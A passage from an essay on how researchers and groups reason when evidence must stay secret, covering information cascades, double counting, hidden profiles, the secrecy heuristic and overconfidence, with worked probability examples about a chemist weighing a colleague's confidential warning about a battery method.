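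This makes XOR a poor guide to ideal reasoners but a better one to researchers with secrets. The dice players succeed only because they state their credences to a tenth of a percentage point and know exactly how to decode them. If they rounded to the nearest 5%, they would say 15% whatever they rolled. More importantly, a sufficiently precise credence can disclose the evidence, so an official who forbids the colleague to name the electrolyte would also have to forbid any number from which the chemist could deduce it.

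### Complements and substitutes

Alice can learn nothing about the question from her coin alone, but she could answer it if she also knew how Bob's landed. Two pieces of evidence like this are *informational complements*. Two pieces of evidence are *substitutes* if each is less useful to someone who already has the other, as when Alice and Bob have seen the same coin. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, proved that if people who hold substitutes reach agreement, they agree on the credence that their pooled evidence supports.

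To state their condition, score a credence by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let "error" be the average score. The condition is

error(Bob's) − error(both) ≤ error(neither) − error(Alice's)

where the brackets show whose evidence a person has. The left side is how much Alice's evidence helps someone who already has Bob's, and the right side is how much it helps someone who has neither. In words, Alice's evidence must never be more useful to people who know Bob's than to people who don't. This has to remain true whatever has already come out about either person's evidence.

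In the XOR case, someone who has seen one coin or neither assigns a probability of 1/2 and has an error of 1/4, while someone who has seen both has an error of 0. The left side is therefore 1/4 and the right side is 0, which violates the condition. If Alice and Bob have seen the same coin and the question is how it landed, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1/4, so the condition holds.

The theorem guarantees that two people who agree exactly have the credence they would have reached by pooling their evidence, but the proven bound is loose when they agree only approximately. To guarantee a typical error of no more than ten percentage points, their credences would typically have to be within about a hundredth of a percentage point of each other. People may do much better than this worst case.

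Later work has relaxed the condition, but it still doesn't help with XOR. Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, show that ideal reasoners who agree always do at least as well as the best linear formula using both people's evidence, whatever their prior. For the two coins, though, the best linear formula always gives 1/2. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies people who must choose an action together. It proves that the value of reaching agreement falls exponentially with the number of bits they would need to exchange to solve the problem properly. The earlier conditions, including that of Frongillo and colleagues, cover only problems for which a fixed number of bits is enough.

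How much a field loses by hearing only conclusions depends on what kind of evidence is secret. Kong and Schoenebeck treat pieces of evidence as substitutes if they are independent of each other once the answer is known, and as complements if they are independent before it is known. Repeated measurements are substitutes by this test. If two laboratories run the same fire test on separate batches of cells, and their errors are unrelated, they can share only their credences and lose little.

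Evidence about mechanisms and conditions is more likely to be a complement. For example, the temperature at which a cell fails matters only to someone who knows how hot the cells will get. An organisation creates complements deliberately when it divides a dangerous recipe among several people so that none of them can use it alone. Hazardous evidence is a particular worry because its holders have to keep the mechanism vague.

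A critic's knowledge is often a complement too. Suppose the chemist knows that one brand of temperature sensor reads too high. The chemist cannot use this fact to judge whether the method fails without knowing which brand the colleague used. If the colleague used that brand, the fact may undermine the whole warning. But until the chemist learns the brand, the fact does not affect the chemist's credence, so the colleague cannot discover it by asking for that credence. When a field exchanges only conclusions, it loses much of its ability to find this kind of mistake.

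An example in *Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that the same files can be substitutes for one question and complements for another. Two laboratories might each have a full record of whether the cells caught fire but only half of the data needed to explain why. They could exchange credences about whether the cells are dangerous without losing anything, but they would have to share the data to find the cause.

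People who hold complements may also have a motive to keep quiet. In prediction markets, people earn money by moving the price towards the truth. Kong and Schoenebeck confirm an earlier result that traders in these markets earn most by revealing substitutes as soon as possible and complements as late as possible.

### Counting one result three times

Exchanging conclusions can also make a field overconfident. Suppose three colleagues each tell the chemist that the method probably fails. All three are repeating one hidden result, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and none of them is allowed to say where it came from. If the chemist starts at even odds, the correct update is to multiply by 4 once, which gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability that the method fails. But a chemist who assumes the reports are independent will multiply by 4 three times and get 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

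This double counting makes the method's chance of working look about thirteen times smaller than it is. If the chemist made a hundred judgements like this one, about twenty would be wrong, instead of the one or two that a credence of 98.5% implies.

If the evidence were open, the chemist could look up what each colleague relied on and see that it was the same experiment. Hidden sources prevent this check, and the details that a colleague cuts to protect a source are often the ones that would show that two reports share it. The colleagues themselves may not know that they share a source if each heard the result in confidence from someone else. The chemist also cannot compare the reports for shared mistakes or odd phrases, because a report that says only "it probably fails" contains none.

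Even ideal reasoners can't overcome this. In another example from the LessWrong review, a coin lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal chances, and someone tosses it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two tosses, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads. After they tell each other this, both become about 94% confident. The right answer is 90% if they saw the same toss and about 99% if they saw different ones. They could settle it by saying which toss they each saw, but people who hold evidence they can't share may be unable to give this kind of detail.

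The chemist can do something similar. Suppose this kind of result turns up for 80% of methods that fail and 20% of methods that work. Suppose also that, before hearing the reports, the chemist thought it equally likely that the three colleagues shared one source or had three separate ones.

| What the chemist assumes | Combined likelihood ratio | Credence that the method fails |
|---|---|---|
| One shared source | 4 | 80% |
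| One or three sources, equally likely at first | 6.3 | 86% |
| Three independent sources | 64 | 98.5% |

The middle figure is closer to 80% than to 98.5% because unanimity makes a shared source more likely. Three independent results often conflict, whereas people who all repeat one result always agree.

Fear of double counting can cause the opposite error. If the three colleagues had independent evidence, a chemist who counted it only once would stay at 80% when the right figure was 98.5%. Other relationships between pieces of evidence matter besides overlap. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of several medical tests for one disease. Some may tend to give false positives together, so treating them as independent exaggerates what they show, while others may detect different subtypes and complement each other. A patient who doesn't know how the tests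 are related cannot work out what the results mean, even with all of them available.

Overlap grows as people talk. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, describe a model in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with the average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. Everyone ends up agreeing, but each person's influence depends on their connections and not on how good their evidence is. Suppose one laboratory talks to ten others that do not talk to one another, and everyone weights all the opinions they hear equally. The central laboratory's first opinion then gets about 35% of the weight in the final consensus, and each of the others gets about 6%. Mossel and Tamuz warn that models like this have very limited implications for real life. Still, the mechanism is plausible for a well-connected holder whose conclusion reaches the chemist by several routes. (Researchers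 may also stop voicing their own doubts once others have spoken, which can start an information cascade.)

### Reporting impressions separately

One proposed remedy is for researchers to report two credences. The first is their own impression, based only on evidence they have assessed themselves. The second is their all-things-considered view, which also takes account of what other people think. Other researchers then combine only the impressions, because the all-things-considered views already include other people's opinions.

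This works well when the overlap comes from deference. Suppose only the first of the three colleagues has seen the hidden result, and the other two believe it on that colleague's word. All three have an all-things-considered view of 80%, but their impressions are 80%, 50% and 50%. Starting from even odds, these impressions correspond to likelihood ratios of 4, 1 and 1, which the chemist multiplies to get the right answer, 80%. The remedy also lets researchers pursue an idea they find promising while admitting that most experts are probably right to reject it.

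This remedy fails when the colleagues have all seen the same hidden file. Each colleague's honest impression is then 80%, and multiplying the ratios again gives 98.5%. To correct for this, the chemist would need to know which evidence each impression came from. The remedy also doesn't help with complementary evidence, since both impressions in the XOR case are 1/2.

Reporting both an impression and an all-things-considered view can reveal a secret. A researcher who gives 50% for the first and 80% for the second has disclosed that somebody told them something. If they must keep that secret, they may have to report 50% twice, or nothing. People may also find it hard to separate the two, since someone who has heard that a method fails will probably read their own ambiguous results differently. Reporting impressions is still worth doing because it removes some of the overlap between researchers'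 reports, but matching impressions don't prove that the evidence is independent.

### Deferring to one's own group

Researchers often give extra weight to people they know because they think their own group is better informed. Hidden evidence makes this tempting, because members can say that outsiders would agree if they had seen the evidence. In *Ingroup Deference*, Trammell objects that a disagreement cannot be due only to a difference in information. By Aumann's theorem, outsiders who shared the group's prior and trusted its reasoning would have moved towards its view once they learned it, even without seeing the evidence. If they know the group's view and still reject it, they must doubt its prior or its reasoning. Their doubt is evidence too, and a group that discards it can easily become an echo chamber.

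Trammell had long held that members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, should defer to one another no more than to anyone else. Trammell now argues that members should give the group's beliefs on a question extra weight if they know that the group started with ordinary beliefs and changed them because of what it learned. They should give those beliefs less weight if they were unusual from the beginning. Trammell therefore gives the movement's beliefs more weight on whether AI will cause explosive economic growth, because many members changed their minds after research, and less on polyamory, because the movement seems to attract people who were already open to it.

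A numerical example shows how much the history of a belief can matter. Half of a population are sceptics, who start with a credence of 1/3 in some claim, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. A researcher investigates. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the findings justify raising a credence by 1/6, a 1 in 10 chance that they justify lowering it by 1/6, and an 8 in 10 chance that they are uninformative. The researcher then announces a credence of 1/2. The researcher could be a sceptic who found supporting evidence or an enthusiast who found nothing informative, and the second is eight times as likely. A sceptic who hears only the announcement should therefore move from 33% to about 35%, while one who also knows that the researcher started as a sceptic should move to 50%.

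Members of a group can misuse this rule, since most people like to think their friends' beliefs came from learning. Trammell says people should be somewhat more suspicious of themselves if they end up agreeing with their group on most controversial questions. A member who hasn't seen the hidden evidence also can't easily tell whether the group learned from it or merely read existing beliefs into it.

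The example suggests that a holder can sometimes usefully disclose what they believed before they saw the evidence. If the colleague went from 20% to 83% on seeing the battery data, the chemist can infer that the colleague gave the data a likelihood ratio of about 20. If the colleague had started at 80%, the same 83% would imply a ratio of only about 1.2.

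## How a group settles on a wrong view while its reasons stay private

Researchers often don't even learn their colleagues' credences. They may see only which methods their colleagues use or avoid. A whole field can then settle on a wrong view even though its members' combined private evidence would have shown them the right one.

People call this "groupthink", but the word covers three processes with different remedies. Members may hide their doubts to keep the group's approval. They may sensibly copy the people who chose before them. Or they may watch one another agree for so long that they discount the new evidence each of them is collecting.

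### Pressure to conform

The psychologist Janis popularised the term "groupthink" in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), a study of American foreign policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Janis argued that in a close-knit group the wish for unanimity can override members' judgement. Members keep doubts to themselves, take one another's silence for agreement and pressure anyone who objects. Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser to President Kennedy, had opposed the invasion in writing but said little in the decisive meetings, and later reproached himself for saying so little.

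Janis mostly studied decisions already known to be disasters, so his cases show how pressure can silence people, but not how often it does or how often a united group is right. Others have since applied his term, groupthink, much more widely, notably to the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons. Janis also thought that groups cut off from outside opinion were more vulnerable, and a rule against sharing evidence cuts a group off almost by design.

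One remedy is to collect each person's judgement confidentially instead of in a public discussion. *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (Rahimian and Jadbabaie, 2016) cites this advice from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Confidentiality helps if people are hiding what they think, but much less if they have concluded that the group is probably right.

### A cascade, step by step

In an *information cascade*, people copy earlier choices regardless of their own evidence, and so stop revealing what they privately know. Banerjee described the process in 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch described it independently the same year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In the second paper's model, cascades form even though everyone reasons correctly and no one wants to conform.

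Suppose researchers decide one after another whether to use a new battery method. Before any tests, the method is equally likely to work or fail. Each researcher runs a private test that gives the right answer two times in three, so a result has a likelihood ratio of 2. Each sees what earlier researchers chose but not their test results. Anyone who finds the two possibilities equally likely tosses a coin to decide.

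Nora goes first and follows her test. Suppose it goes badly and she avoids the method. Omar, who goes next, can work out her result from her choice. If his own test also goes badly, he avoids the method too. If it goes well, the two results cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose Omar also avoids the method, and then Pia's test goes well. Nora's choice counts 2 to 1 against the method, but Omar's counts for less because he may have had a good result and avoided the method on a coin toss. After seeing Nora avoid it, he would avoid it too with probability 5/6 if it fails (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) and 2/3 if it works (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2). His choice therefore counts 5 to 4 against the method, and the two choices together count 2.5 to 1. Pia's good result halves this to 1.25 to 1, which leaves a 56% chance that the method fails, so she should avoid it despite her own test.

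Pia would have avoided the method whatever her test showed, so Raj, who comes next, learns nothing about the result from her choice. He faces the same odds she did and also avoids the method, as does everyone after him, so the field stops learning after two tests.

To find how often this happens to a good method, suppose that the method works and consider what Nora and Omar might do.

| Choices of Nora and Omar | Calculation | Chance |
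|---|---|---|
| Both use it | 2/3 × 5/6 | 5/9 |
| Both avoid it | 1/3 × 2/3 | 2/9 |
| They choose differently | 2/3 × 1/6 + 1/3 × 1/3 | 2/9 |

If they choose differently, their test results must have differed too. These cancel out, so Pia and Raj start afresh as though they were Nora and Omar. This can't continue for long, since the chance that five pairs in a row all split is about 1 in 1,800. Sooner or later a pair agrees, and the chance that it agrees on the wrong choice is

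(2/9) ÷ (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7

or about 29%. A researcher who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, so copying barely helps. If a hundred researchers pooled their results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

The exact figure depends on how people break ties. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, assume that someone who is undecided follows their own test. Omar's choice then always reveals his result, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to 1 in 5.

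The researchers in a cascade can be perfectly calibrated, but onlookers are likely to go wrong. Someone who sees a hundred laboratories avoid the method may assume that a hundred tests went badly, but the choices support a credence of only 5/7, or 71%, that the method fails. The figure was the same after the second laboratory's choice. The onlooker's error resembles double counting, except that most of the test results being counted were never passed on.

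Peer review could produce the same pattern. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch imagine a second referee who hears that another journal has already rejected a paper. Referees are fallible, so the news is a reason to lean towards rejection. A third referee who hears of two rejections has even more reason to reject the paper, though the second referee may have been following the first.

### How easily a cascade breaks

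A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can end it. Suppose Raj publishes a good test result after Nora, Omar and Pia have all avoided the method. The public evidence against it falls from 2.5:1 to 1.25:1. That one result is enough to make private tests affect decisions again, because the next researcher whose own test goes well will put the odds at 1.6:1 in the method's favour and use it.

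Agreement that comes from pressure to conform is more rigid than a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that sanctions against dissenters, or a liking for conformity, produce uniform behaviour that small shocks can't break. A consensus that survives the release of modest contrary evidence is therefore a reason to suspect pressure. But when a rule prevents Raj from publishing, a cascade may last just as long, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the two apart.

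Someone with much stronger private evidence can also break a cascade by acting on it. Only a researcher whose evidence outweighs the public odds of 2.5 to 1 against the method would sensibly use it, so colleagues who trust that researcher's judgement can infer that the evidence is strong. A researcher with equally strong evidence against the method would avoid it like everyone else, and colleagues would learn nothing from that choice.

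People copy others less readily than the model predicts. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of cascade experiments which found that participants follow their own information more often than is best for them. This makes their own choices somewhat less accurate but lets everyone after them learn from what they saw.

### Rational groupthink

Each researcher in a cascade chooses once, but real researchers can reconsider as evidence comes in. *Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) studies a group whose members can reconsider. In each round, every member receives a new private test result, chooses an action and then sees what the others chose, but never sees their results. Members update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and each picks the action that looks best for that round.

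Suppose the method works, but the early tests go badly and everyone avoids it. Each researcher then sees the others continue to avoid it, which is further evidence against the method because anyone with very good results would have switched. A researcher whose own results improve therefore needs increasingly strong results to justify switching. Everyone is in this position, so their choices become correlated even though their test results are independent.

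How strong a researcher's results must be to justify switching views depends on how readily the others would switch. If slight evidence would have moved them, their failure to switch is a strong reason to keep the current view, so the researcher should demand more evidence than if only overwhelming evidence would have moved them. Harel and colleagues calculate the point at which the researcher's standard of evidence and the others' balance, and from it the chance that the whole group is still wrong after many rounds.

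They also prove that when a group has been unanimously wrong for a long time, it becomes almost certain that every member's own test results, taken alone, point to the right answer. Each member overrules those results because everyone else seems to disagree. This kind of error requires a group, because someone working alone who is still choosing wrongly must have misleading results.

The group does get the answer right eventually, because new results keep arriving. The question is how quickly its errors die out. For one person working alone, the chance of choosing wrongly after t rounds shrinks roughly like

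e^(−rt)

where r is the speed of learning. If n people share their results, the speed is n times as high. If they see only one another's choices, and the results are normal signals (measurements whose errors follow a bell curve), it is at most

4 × (√n / (√n + 1))²

times the speed of one person.

| People in the group | Speed if they share results | Highest possible speed if they see only choices |
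|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.9 |

The last column never reaches 4, so four people who share their results will eventually make fewer mistakes than any number of people who see only one another's choices.

The word "eventually" matters here. If each test is reasonably informative, a very large group is likely to be right by the second round, because the first-round choices are independent and the majority is usually correct. The theorem limits how fast the remaining errors disappear after that, but it does not imply that large groups are usually wrong.

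The early rounds are more worrying when each person has only a small part of the evidence. Harel and colleagues consider larger and larger groups, with each member's tests getting noisier as the group grows so that the total evidence arriving in each round stays the same. For any number of rounds, everyone in a large enough group will almost certainly follow the first-round majority throughout. In their example this majority is right at most 84% of the time, whereas people who pooled their results would be right about 98% of the time after four rounds.

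### Is short-sightedness to blame?

Harel and colleagues assume that people are *myopic*, caring only about the current round. A more far-sighted researcher might accept a worse result now and try the method to see how others respond. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, show that the limit still holds when people are patient, and when each person sees only some of the others, provided that information can travel from anyone to anyone. If each test is right 90% of the time, no such network learns more than ten times as fast as one person, so a community of 1,000 wastes at least 99% of its evidence.

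Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, drops the assumption that people are rational. Even if a planner told everyone how to act, the slowest learner could not learn faster than a fixed rate, however large the group. To choose correctly nearly all the time, as the planner wants, people must go along with a well-founded consensus, but they reveal their private evidence only if they sometimes act on it against the consensus.

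Brandl also considers people who show their evidence to their neighbours in the network. The speed of learning then depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood, not that of the whole community. If a field divides its secrets among many small circles whose members may talk freely to each other, adding more circles won't remove this limit.

Agranov and colleagues tested a similar situation with 606 participants, who guessed over 20 rounds whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. The split was six to four, and each person saw one ball drawn per round. Those who also saw other people's guesses did significantly better than those who saw only their own draws. But groups of eight did no better than groups of four, although ideal reasoners would have been right slightly more often in the larger groups (90% against 86% in the last round).

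Copying had an unexpected benefit in the same experiment. When everyone could see all the draws, other people's guesses added no information about the urn, yet people who saw those guesses were correct about 5% more often. They relied on others mainly when the draws were nearly balanced and the majority colour was hard to judge. Other people's choices can therefore correct mistakes in reading evidence, even in a group that copies often.

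### Why a probability carries more than a verdict

All these limits depend on actions being *coarse*, meaning that people have only a few options. Pia would have avoided the method whether her test went well or badly. If the researchers had announced probabilities instead, hers would have depended on her result.

Suppose Nora's and Omar's tests both go badly. Nora says there is a 67% chance that the method fails, and Omar says 80%. Pia's test goes well, so she says 67%. She still avoids the method, but everyone can see that her test lowered the estimate. Raj can take her test into account, and no cascade starts.

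Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their 2021 survey that people eventually learn the truth if even small changes in belief alter what they do. A wide choice of actions doesn't guarantee this. In Banerjee's model, people can choose any point on a line, but only the exactly right point earns a reward. Someone whose evidence shifts slightly therefore has no reason to shift their choice slightly, and the group can still settle on a wrong point.

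In another example from the survey, people can choose any number up to 3/4 but none above it. Everyone whose credence is higher than that has to choose 3/4, so a cascade can start once the public evidence is strong enough. The same could happen to experts who report on a scale that stops at "high confidence". Their reports would stop changing just when the group was becoming sure, and would no longer reflect contrary evidence.

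Sharing credences can also mislead people who combine them badly. Rahimian and Jadbabaie model a group whose members repeatedly hear one another's credences and multiply them together. The members end up ruling out the less likely answers altogether, although their limited initial evidence doesn't justify that.

### Hidden profiles

Groups can also choose wrongly when their members are free to share everything they know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose among three invented candidates for student president. When every member read all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, each member received only some of that candidate's good points, so a rival looked better to most members. Together they still had all the information, but fewer than a quarter of these groups chose the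 best candidate.

Three laboratories comparing methods A and B can face what psychologists call a *hidden profile*. Suppose they all know the same two facts in favour of B, and each also knows a different fact in favour of A. Each laboratory sees two points for B and one for A, so all three vote for B, even though together they have three points for A and two for B.

Reasons can stay private even when a group talks, because groups spend most of a discussion on what everyone already knows. Donovan, in *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, describes this focus on shared knowledge as a repeated finding in groups whose members have different expertise. A fact known to four people is more likely to come up than a fact known to one, because any of the four can mention it.

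*Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared than unshared information, and the difference was two standard deviations, where psychologists usually call 0.8 large. Groups with a hidden profile, in which members have to pool their unshared facts to identify the best answer, were about eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that brought up a larger share of their unshared facts made better decisions. Whether they talked face to face or by computer made no difference.

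These effects are large, but the experimenters divided the facts so that each person's share would be misleading. In a real field, the facts that only one laboratory knows will often support what everyone else believes. The experiments therefore show how badly discussion can fail, but they don't measure how often research communities go wrong in this way.

Mentioning a fact may also not be enough to change a group's view. Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch (2012, *How to achieve synergy in group decision making*) draw on more than 25 years of research to distinguish between discussing information and processing it. They argue that groups need to do both thoroughly and without bias. Laboratory members who arrive convinced of B could hear all three points for A and still discount them.

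### When sharing is forbidden

In a hidden-profile group, members fail to share facts that they could share. A chair can fix this by asking each member what they know that the others don't. The same question may get no answer if members hold evidence they can't disclose.

People who are forbidden to share evidence usually know exactly what they are withholding, and can often at least say that they are withholding something. The others can then treat the group's conclusion as provisional and stop taking the holder's silence for agreement. Students in a hidden-profile experiment may fail to give this warning because they don't realise that a fact on their sheet is missing from everyone else's.

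People who cannot share their evidence may also be able to report a probability. In the example of the three laboratories, suppose that A and B start out equally likely to be better and that each fact has a likelihood ratio of 2. The two shared facts alone would put the chance that A is better at 20%. Each laboratory also has its own fact, which raises its estimate to 33%. If the laboratories voted, all three would choose B. But a listener who knows the shared facts can see that something else has doubled each laboratory's odds on A, from 1:4 to 1:2. If the hidden facts are independent, the listener can double the original 1:4 three times, which gives odds of 2:1 in favour of A, or 67%.

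This doesn't work if the hidden facts are informational complements, like the two coins, or if they might all be the same fact. A ban, unlike forgetfulness, may also be selective. If a rule covers only evidence of danger, for example, reassuring results circulate and alarming ones don't, so more discussion makes the group more confident without making it better informed.

### Acting on someone else's conclusion

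Even a correct conclusion may be of limited use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Benson-Tilsen grants that deferring often makes sense but argues that opinions adopted through deference work poorly as beliefs, because without the detail that produced them, people can't use them to guide action well or revise them correctly when new evidence arrives.

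Suppose the chemist adopts the colleague's view that the method has an 83% chance of failing. A supplier then starts selling cells with a better separator, the sheet that keeps the electrodes apart. If the failures in the hidden data began at the separator, the chemist should become much more hopeful, but if they began elsewhere, the new cells should make no difference to the estimate. The colleague could update at once, but the chemist has only the number and can't tell what should change it. The chemist also can't tell whether to redesign the test, buy different cells or drop the project.

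Benson-Tilsen also argues that deference harms a group over time. People who expect to defer have less reason to look for evidence, so less of it reaches the group. Their beliefs become correlated, and they leave promising alternatives unexplored. They may copy beliefs that a respected figure only appears to hold, perhaps for public relations. Hype and fraud also attract resources more easily, especially if people choose whom to follow by how many followers someone already has. Benson-Tilsen does not measure the size of these effects, though the cascade models support the worry about lost evidence.

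The main defence of deference is that specialisation is impossible without it, as Hardwig's example of 99 physicists illustrates. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post says that delegating beliefs saves a lot of effort and probably makes people more accurate, provided they defer to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. Deferring to the mainstream protects less against error when the mainstream view may itself have come from a cascade.

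Another commenter suggests that the answer depends on a person's role. Researchers who hope to make progress on a topic should be especially wary of deferring about it, but they can still defer about what is worth investigating. When someone they trust is confident of a surprising claim, they look into the question themselves instead of adopting the answer. For the chemist, that would mean running the three-month trial. But a fire officer who has to decide tomorrow whether to approve a battery store should probably act on the warning.

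A researcher who acts on her own evidence instead of the consensus can be right less often. If Pia used the method because her own test went well, she would be right 44% of the time instead of 56%, but everyone after her would benefit from her test. If she were allowed to publish her result, she could help them and still follow the consensus in her own work.

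## How accurately people judge secret information

The chemist has no reliable figure for how often warnings like the colleague's are groundless, so the secrecy itself may sway the chemist's judgement. People who hold secret evidence can make mistakes too, because extra evidence can make them surer without making them more accurate. Researchers have studied both problems, though mostly with political documents and forecasts rather than scientific evidence.

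### The secrecy heuristic

The *secrecy heuristic* is the tendency to rate the same information as better when it is labeled secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reported three experiments on it, all about US foreign policy. In the first, people gave more weight to secret information than to public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

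The second experiment used two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council. They took opposite sides on whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. Participants were told that one of the papers, chosen at random, had once been classified, according to a newspaper article by the researchers quoted in Schneier on Security's *Secret Information Is More Trusted*. Most people thought that paper was more accurate and better reasoned. The third experiment used only the National Security Council paper. People again rated it more highly when they thought it was secret, and they thought better of a decision based on secret information.

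In *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013), the average rating on a scale from 1 to 11 was 7.46 for secret information and 6.93 for public information. The gap was only about half a point, or 5% of the scale. It could tip a close decision, but it doesn't suggest that people believe whatever a secret document says.

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments directly, but researchers have tested similar situations. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments on what happens when unnamed officials selectively reveal foreign policy secrets, and argues that this can raise public support for using force because people infer that the policy is succeeding. Parker and colleagues found less uniform results when they showed people COVID-19 headlines described as censored. The framing drove liberals and conservatives further apart,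 according to PsyPost's *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines*. However, a censor usually objects to a claim, whereas an agency that classifies its own report may well believe it, so the labels "censored" and "classified" give people different reasons to trust what they read.

### When a secret label should count

In The New York Times, Van Boven and Judd wrote that people "inflate" the value of information simply because it is secret. The word implies that people are making a mistake, but the experiments don't quite establish that. Participants didn't know that the labels had been assigned at random. For all they knew, the classified paper drew on intercepted messages that weren't available for the public one.

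Richey summarises the reasons Travers and colleagues gave for why the habit might develop. Secret information is sometimes better, especially in strategic settings, such as when an investor knows something the market doesn't. People also learn from experience that secrets tend to be interesting, and they see governments spend heavily on keeping and uncovering them. Only the first is a good reason to think a particular secret is accurate.

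The extra weight a "secret" label deserves depends on how often secret and public reports are right. Suppose secret reports on a yes-or-no question are right 70% of the time and public ones 60%, whichever answer is true. A secret report then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 and a public one 1.5. Someone who started at even odds should become 70% confident in a secret report's answer but only 60% confident in a public one's, so treating the two alike would be an error. Following the secrecy heuristic would be an error if the figures were reversed.

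Outsiders seldom know how accurate a holder's secret information has been, and the holders often don't either. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate their forecasts are. A secret classification is also weak evidence that information is accurate, because officials classify information when its release would do harm, and releasing false information can be as harmful as releasing true information. For example, publishing a false rumour passed on by a spy could expose the spy as surely as publishing a fact.

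The participants in these experiments could read the papers and judge the arguments themselves, so they had less reason to rely on the label. The chemist has no document to read and therefore has more reason to consider what kind of source the colleague seems to have. But if the chemist overrates that source, nothing in the warning would correct the mistake.

### More information, more confidence

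The best-known evidence that information can mislead the person who has it comes from a clinical case. Oskamp (1965), in *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments*, gave eight clinical psychologists and 24 psychology students the life story of a young man in four instalments. After each instalment, the participants answered the same 25 questions about his personality and behaviour, each with five possible answers, and stated how confident they were.

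Participants' average confidence rose from 33% after the first instalment to 53% after the last, but their accuracy rose only from 26% to 28%. Guessing would have given 20%. Their overconfidence grew from about 7 percentage points to 25.

In 1973, the psychologist Paul Slovic and Bernard Corrigan tested whether more information improved the predictions of eight experienced horse-race handicappers. Each handicapper chose the items he found most useful from a list of 88 facts about a horse and its past races. He then predicted the results of real races, with the names removed, using 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 of those items. The handicappers picked the winner about 17% of the time however many items they had. Their confidence nearly matched their accuracy with five items, at 19%, but rose to over 30% with 40.

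Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, applied these studies to intelligence work in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He argued that once experienced analysts have the minimum they need for an informed judgement, further information generally makes them more confident but not more accurate. He thought people overestimate how many factors they use, and that a few usually determine their conclusions. In his view, more detail about a factor the analyst has already considered adds little, but learning that the factor has changed, or that a different one matters more, can improve a forecast.

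Heuer's distinction applies to the battery data. After testing another thousand cells of the same type in the same conditions, the colleague may feel much surer but know little more about whether the method would fail on the chemist's cells. A test that showed which electrolyte caused the failures would be far more useful. The chemist could therefore ask what kind of evidence the colleague has added since first forming a view, which the colleague may be able to answer without describing the data.

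Three later studies, reported in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008), also found that confidence grew faster than accuracy as people received more information. As news came in during a US government forecasting tournament, however, volunteers' accuracy and confidence rose at about the same rate, and the volunteers were only about 3% overconfident. They had to give numerical forecasts that the organisers would score, and their questions usually had clear answers within months.

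None of these studies involved secrets. They show that a person's confidence may grow faster than their evidence justifies, but not that secrecy makes this worse. It plausibly could, since people who can't show their evidence to critics get fewer chances to discover that they have misread it.

### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

Daniel Ellsberg, the defence analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, described another danger in his memoir *Secrets* (2002). He recalled talking in late 1968 with Henry Kissinger, who was about to become President Nixon's national security adviser and gain access to kinds of intelligence he had not known existed.

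Ellsberg told Kissinger that access to secret information would exhilarate him at first. He would then feel foolish for having written about these subjects for years without it, and within weeks he would start to think that everyone who still lacked it was a fool. After a few years he would notice that the secret material was often wrong or incomplete. By then, however, he would find it very hard to learn from anyone without a clearance, because he would listen to them wondering only what they would say if they knew what he knew. He would also have to mislead them about what he knew, so he would come to think mainly about what he wanted them to believe.

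This is Ellsberg's own recollection, published more than thirty years later, of advice he based on his career and on watching his colleagues. He had strong views about official secrecy, and he could not compare the officials he knew with similar people who had never received a clearance.

The reasoning he warned against is sound when the holder of secret information has all of the other person's evidence and more, as in Eder and Brössel's simplest case. The mistake is to assume that this is always so. An expert without a clearance may have spent years in a country that an official knows only from intercepts. An official who stops listening to the expert misses that knowledge, and the expert never learns that it would have mattered.

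### How accurate Canada's analysts were

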